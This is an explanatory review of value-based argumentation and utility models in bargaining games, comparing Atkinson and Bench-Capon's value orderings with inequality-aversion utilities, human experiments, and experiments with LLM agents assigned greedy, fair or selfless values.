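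The last reason is that agents with social values may do better as a group. The prisoner's dilemma, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon analyse with the same method, shows how this could work. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. A player always gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who care only about money end up with 1 each. If both would feel guilty about exploiting a cooperator and rank avoiding guilt above money, they cooperate and get 3 each. But a guilt-prone agent gets nothing when it meets a defector.

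So the best values for an agent may depend on the company it keeps. The 2009 paper proposes three orderings:

- a selfish one for closed systems, where the designers know which agents will take part;
- an altruistic one for very open systems, where an agent may meet anyone;
- a responsive one, which adapts to the other party, for systems in between.

The ultimatum model gives some support to the selfish ordering in closed systems. If every responder ranks money first, they all accept any positive offer, so no money is wasted. The model also explains why a proposer should be more generous among strangers. Offering 10 out of 100 earns the proposer 90 if the responder accepts, while offering half earns a safe 50. Offering half therefore earns more on average if more than four in nine responders would refuse the 10.

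The case for altruism is weaker when the agent is the responder. An altruistic responder that accepts any offer invites low ones, and it is most likely to meet agents that exploit this in a very open system. Bench-Capon, Atkinson and McBurney proposed an experiment to compare the three orderings but didn't run it, so their recommendations remain conjectures.

They also argue that an agent gains from learning why its offer was refused. Suppose a responder refuses an offer of 30. If the responder finds 30 insulting, an offer of 40 might succeed next time, but if the objection is that the split is unequal, only an offer of half will succeed. The reason matters even more with an Au responder who refuses 60, because an agent that hears only "no" might raise its offer when it should lower it.

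A selfish maximiser could also use such reasons, but it would need a way to represent them, such as an explicit list of values. Morgan and Wyner make the related point in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values* that explicit reasoning in general makes an agent's decisions easier to trace and explain. However, responders can lie about their reasons. Someone who would accept 40 has an incentive to claim a commitment to equality if doing so would get them 50.

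### Language models with assigned values

Researchers have since given simple values to agents built on large language models and had them play the ultimatum game. These experiments test whether a designer can control how an agent bargains by telling it what to care about. They don't test the 2009 model directly, because the agents follow written instructions and don't compute preferred extensions.

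In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told agents to be greedy, fair or selfless and ran 2,700 games with six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The players had $10 to divide. A refusal led to another round, and both players got nothing if they had not agreed after five rounds. Refusing an offer was therefore much less risky than in the ordinary game, where a single refusal leaves both players with nothing.

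The agents usually picked an opening strategy that matched their instructions. Greedy agents chose a greedy strategy in 896 of 899 games, fair agents a fair one in 848 of 900, and selfless agents a generous one in 740 of 899. But greedy proposers claimed only 60–64% of the money on average, while Yadav and colleagues had expected at least 70%, based on earlier research with people. The researchers suspect the models claimed less because companies had trained them to be cooperative, though they did not compare them with models that lacked this training.

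Two greedy agents still reached a deal in about 94% of games, and two fair agents always did. The extra rounds gave greedy agents time to back down, so this result does not necessarily favour selfish agents in closed systems. The agents also kept their reasoning private, so the experiment did not measure the benefits of explaining a refusal.

It is harder to tell which values a language model acts on when it replies to an offer. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, had Llama 3.3 70B play the responder. They could move the lowest offer it would accept from about 10 tokens out of 100 to about 40 by changing the mix of acceptances and refusals in a set of worked examples. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, to detect altruism. They labelled every acceptance in the training data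 as high altruism and every refusal as low.

This is risky because, in the 2009 model, a responder who accepts 10 out of 100 may simply want the money, while one who refuses may care about equality. A probe trained on these labels could have learned to detect willingness to accept offers, whatever the motive.

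## Value orderings compared with utility functions

In 2008, Atkinson and Bench-Capon gave five reasons besides framing for preferring a ranking of values to a utility function. Some are much stronger than others. In 2016, they added numerical weights to their own model.

### The other objections to utility

They argue that a utility function becomes complicated if it has to separate the values people maximise from those they satisfice. This is the weakest of the five arguments, because a fixed bonus for giving, like the one in the earlier example, needs only one term and avoids the tie between gifts of 30 and 70.

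They also find arguments more instructive than a utility function. A dictator who gave 30 because keeping everything would look mean is easier to understand than one who chose an option scoring 110 over one scoring 100. But the explanation is useful only if it is true, and the 2008 paper presents no evidence of how dictators reasoned.

Another objection is that people are "rather bad at attaching numerical weights" to their interests, so they couldn't supply a utility function in advance. This matters more to a designer who has to give a software agent its owner's preferences than to an economist, who can infer the weights from people's choices.

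Atkinson and Bench-Capon also adopt the philosopher John Searle's view that preferences are usually a product of practical reasoning rather than an input to it. Someone may not know whether they care more about money or equality until they see what they would do under each ranking. This seems true of many hard decisions. But nobody can compute a preferred extension without a ranking, so the framework also takes preferences as an input. It helps by showing what follows from each ranking, and a utility model could do the same for different weights.

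The strongest objection concerns trade-offs. With a utility function, a big enough gain in one value makes up for a loss in any other. Atkinson and Bench-Capon reply that some risks are too great to run for a small benefit, however unlikely the harm. A ranking of values fits this view, because no amount of a lower value outweighs a higher one.

When outcomes are certain, numerical weights can reproduce a ranking of values. Suppose five values have weights of 81, 27, 9, 3 and 1, and an option's score is the total weight of the values it promotes minus the total weight of those it demotes. If two options differ on the top value, that difference is worth at least 81 points, and the other four values can offset at most 80. The weights no longer reproduce the ranking when there is risk, because a 1% chance of demoting the top value lowers the expected score by only 0.81 points, less than the 1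 point gained by certainly promoting the lowest value.

People do seem to make trade-offs in the ultimatum game, though. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders refuse less often when the total sum is larger. A responder who simply ranks contentment above money would refuse both $1 out of $10 and $1,000 out of $10,000.

### Inequality aversion

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function with only two weights. In their model, people want money but dislike unequal outcomes, whether they are behind or ahead. If player i receives xᵢ and player j receives xⱼ, player i's utility is:

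- xᵢ − αᵢ(xⱼ − xᵢ) if i has the same as j or less;
- xᵢ − βᵢ(xᵢ − xⱼ) if i has more.

The weight α measures how much a person minds having less than others, and β how much they mind having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α.

A responder with α = 0.5 who is offered 20 out of 100 refuses, because accepting has a utility of 20 − 0.5 × (80 − 20) = −10, while refusing leaves both players with nothing and has a utility of 0. The same responder is indifferent to an offer of 25 and accepts 45, which has a utility of 40. In the 2009 argumentation model, a responder who ranks equality first refuses both 20 and 45. The utility function does better here because its penalty for inequality grows with the gap between the two players' shares.

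But the model can't explain why the Au and Gnau refused generous offers, because accepting 60 out of 100 has a utility of more than 40 for anyone with β below 1. It also predicts that dictators will keep everything if β is below 0.5 and give half if it is above. A gift of 30, the most common in Forsythe's experiment, is never the single best choice.

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, tested whether the two weights describe individual people. Their 72 participants played four games, received no feedback until the end, and were paid for one game chosen at random. They analysed 61 of the players, leaving out 11 whose answers were too inconsistent to yield a value for each weight.

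The offers that players said they would accept in the ultimatum game gave α. A modified dictator game gave β. Players made a series of choices between taking £20 while the other player got nothing and splitting money equally, with the equal split ranging from £0 each to £20 each. Someone who switches to the equal split at £12 each is willing to give up about £8 to remove a gap of £20, so their β is about 0.4.

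Blanco and colleagues then used the weights to predict the same people's other decisions: their offers in the ultimatum game, their contributions to a public good (each £1 contributed paid 70p to each player), and their moves in a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first.

| Predicted choice | Players predicted to make it | Players who made it | Of those predicted | Of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
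| Offer half in the ultimatum game | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute nothing to the public good | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate as first mover | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Defect after the first mover cooperates | 20 | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |

The first row leaves out two players who offered more than half. The prediction about first movers assumes that they know how β varies among the players.

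In the first three rows, the predicted and actual totals are close enough for the difference to be chance. But the predictions about which players would act differently were mostly wrong, since those players behaved much like everyone else. In the last row, the predicted total is badly wrong, yet the players with a low β did defect more often. Blanco and colleagues suspect that the formula reflects different motives in different games, such as a dislike of inequality in one and a wish to return a kindness in another. A person may have one motive strongly and the other only weakly.

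This is also a problem for value rankings. Across the 61 players, α and β had almost no correlation (−0.03), so people who paid to reduce inequality when they were ahead were no more likely to reject it when they were behind. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use a single value, equality, for both situations, so a dictator who shares because they rank equality above money should also refuse unequal offers as a responder. The model can allow for people who do only one of these by attributing their sharing to generosity or their refusals to contentment, but then equality explains less.

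### Weights and probabilities in the 2016 model

In the earlier models, a player picked a desirable joint action and argued for their own part in it. If someone objected that the other player might act differently, the player had to argue that this wouldn't happen, which meant guessing the other's values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon avoided this guesswork in the 2016 model by having the player consider everything that could follow from the player's own action.

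The player gives each value a weight relative to their own money. The utility of an outcome is the total weight of the values it promotes minus the total weight of those it demotes, with money counted by amount. If p is the probability that the other player responds as hoped, the expected utility of an action is:

p × (utility of the hoped-for outcome) + (1 − p) × (utility of the worst alternative)

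This estimate is cautious when things can go wrong in several ways, because it uses the worst alternative. In a two-player game with two moves each, there is only one alternative, so the result is exact.

Their main example is the prisoner's dilemma, which they work through again in a companion paper, *Argument Schemes for Reasoning About the Actions of Others* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon). As before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player can always guarantee at least 1 by defecting, so they measure each player's gains and losses from 1. Let w be the weight a player puts on the other player's money.

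| Outcome | Own gain | Other's gain | Utility | Utility if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | 2 + 2w | 3 |
| Only the other defects | −1 | 4 | −1 + 4w | 1 |
| Only the player defects | 4 | −1 | 4 − w | 3.5 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating has an expected utility of p(2 + 2w) + (1 − p)(4w − 1), and defecting has p(4 − w). The two are equal when

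p = (4w − 1) / (1 + w).

Below w = 1/4 this probability is negative, so defecting is always better. Above w = 2/3 it is greater than 1, so cooperating is always better. In between, the choice depends on what the other player is likely to do. At w = 0.5 the crossover is at p = 0.67.

The direction of the crossover is strange, because at w = 0.5 the player should cooperate if the other is likely to defect, and defect if the other is likely to cooperate. The arithmetic is correct, since a player who cooperates with a defector loses 1 while the other gains 4, and half of 4 is more than 1. But Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that although a parent might accept being exploited in this way for a child, most players would want to avoid it.

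Blanco and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiment supports this doubt. Whatever the first mover had done, the second mover could give up £3 to earn the first mover another £7. Players who valued the other's money at more than 3/7 of their own should have cooperated in both cases, and everyone else should have defected in both. Of the 61 players, 23 cooperated when the first mover had cooperated, but only 4 did so when the first mover had defected.

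Guilt brings the model closer to this pattern, because a player feels it only after defecting against someone who cooperated. With w = 0.5 and a guilt weight of 1, the utility of exploiting a cooperator drops from 3.5 to 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Cooperating was already better against a defector, so it is now better whatever the other player does.

Guilt can also replace concern for the other's money. Suppose w = 0 and guilt has a weight of 3. Against a cooperator, defecting is then worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2, but defecting is still better against a defector. This player cooperates only if the other is more likely than not to cooperate. Similarly, many of the second movers cooperated after the first mover cooperated, but not after the first mover defected.

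### Three kinds of society

Atkinson and Bench-Capon also applied the weights to the ultimatum game, using the same six values as in 2009. Henrich and colleagues had linked higher offers to cooperation outside the family and to trade, so the 2016 paper uses separate sets of weights for cooperative societies, trading societies and societies that are neither.

| Society | Weights above zero | Best offer |
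|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | own money 0.3, generosity 1 | half |
| Trading | own money 0.3, responder's contentment 1 | half |
| Neither | own money 1 | less than 40% |

Atkinson and Bench-Capon call this an encouraging preliminary result, but it is a very modest one because they chose the weights by hand when they already knew the offers. The first two profiles yield the same offer, so an observer could not tell them apart. None of the three yields an offer between 40% and half, where several societies' averages lie. Atkinson and Bench-Capon rank the offers by how much they promote each player's money but give no amounts, so readers can't check the calculation.

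The last row has a more basic problem. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe the low offer as the best choice at every probability of acceptance, but this is true only if responders are equally likely to accept any offer. If everyone accepts half but more than four in nine would refuse 10 out of 100, a proposer who cares only about money does better to offer half. Elsewhere in the paper, they point out that low offers are riskier, but they don't include this risk in the numbers.

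Using probabilities also reintroduces some of the guesswork. A proposer no longer has to know why a responder might refuse, but still has to estimate how often responders will refuse, unless one action is best at every probability.

### What the arguments still add

The 2016 model uses the kind of weights that Atkinson and Bench-Capon had said people could not supply. It is also inconsistent with their point about trade-offs, since a small enough risk to the most important value can now be worth taking. Their utilities can also represent the idea of "enough", because an offer of half earns the same credit for generosity as a larger one. Three of the five objections from 2008 therefore either apply to the new model or no longer count against utility functions.

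A player often needs only a range for the weight on the other player's money, which partly solves the problem of choosing weights. Cooperation is best at any weight above 2/3, so people who use weights of 0.7, 0.8 and 1 can agree to cooperate without choosing a single weight.

The arguments now serve to debate the weights and probabilities. Atkinson and Bench-Capon give three patterns for recommending an action:

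- it is at least as good as the alternatives, however likely the other player is to cooperate;
- its expected utility is never negative, so it does no harm even if something else might be better;
- it is better than the alternatives if the probability of cooperation is above or below a certain point.

Critical questions then ask whether each value is relevant, whether any value is missing, and whether any weight is too high or too low.

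In their example, two people discuss what to do in the prisoner's dilemma. One recommends defecting because it always earns more. The other replies that the opponent's money should count for half as much as one's own, which makes cooperating better if the chance that the opponent cooperates is below 0.67. The first objects that this weight would make them happy to be exploited, and proposes a weight of no more than 0.25. The second keeps the weight at 0.5 and adds guilt, also at 0.5, which is just enough to make cooperating at least as good as defecting in every case.

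An economist could find the same thresholds by varying the weights in a formula. The dialogue adds reasons for changing a weight and rules about who decides. If one person is trying to persuade the other, the listener decides which values count and how much. If the two are making the decision together, they have to agree on this. This helps explain or negotiate a decision, but the arguments are now about a utility function instead of replacing one.

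Atkinson and Bench-Capon returned to the problem of other people's actions in their 2018 journal article, but they did not abandon rankings altogether. In their 2021 overview, they still define an audience as an ordering of values.

### Comparing agents with human players

In *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019) compared simulated agents with people in the ultimatum game. Their human data came from five earlier studies and included 310 first-round games. They scaled the amount to be split to 1,000 and recorded how much proposers demanded for themselves.

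Some of their agents valued both wealth and fairness, in proportions that varied between agents. Others were selfish learners that first chose at random and came to favour whatever had earned them money.

| Players | Average demand | Spread of demands (standard deviation) | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, first round | 562 | 129 | 81% |
| Agents with values | 561 | 104 | 82% |
| Selfish learners | 551 | 259 | 60% |

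The selfish learners made moderate demands only because responders refused so often. People make moderate demands even though responders accept most of them, and so did the agents with values.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because Mercuur and colleagues chose two parameters to bring the model as close as possible to the same two averages, the human demand and the acceptance rate. The parameters were the average difference between the importance of wealth and fairness, and how much that difference varied between agents. The researchers had also tried three formulas for combining the values and kept the one that gave the demands a realistic distribution. The selfish learners had only one adjustable parameter.

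The result does not directly support value-based argumentation either, because these agents maximised a weighted utility and used no arguments or rankings. Mercuur and colleagues considered an alternative in which an option is good enough if it meets a threshold for each value. They rejected it because it gives no way to choose between two options that both pass, the same difficulty as the tie over giving in the 2008 model.

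A stronger test would measure people's values separately and then predict their choices. In 2016, Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggested using a questionnaire to do this, and Mercuur and colleagues propose using survey data to check their parameters. *Modeling Human Decision Making with Defeasible Logic Programming*, which did use argumentation, describes its model as simpler than other leading approaches, but the model emulates survey answers that had already been collected, which is easier than predicting new ones.

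Fixed values also do not easily explain repeated play. Over ten rounds, people's demands rose slightly and their acceptance rate fell and then recovered, whereas an agent with fixed values makes the same demand in every round. Mercuur and colleagues therefore added agents that follow norms by doing what they think the other side expects, based on the demands and replies they have seen. With about ten of these among 32 agents, most of the averages fell within the range of the human data, but no mixture reproduced the recovery in acceptance after the fifth round.
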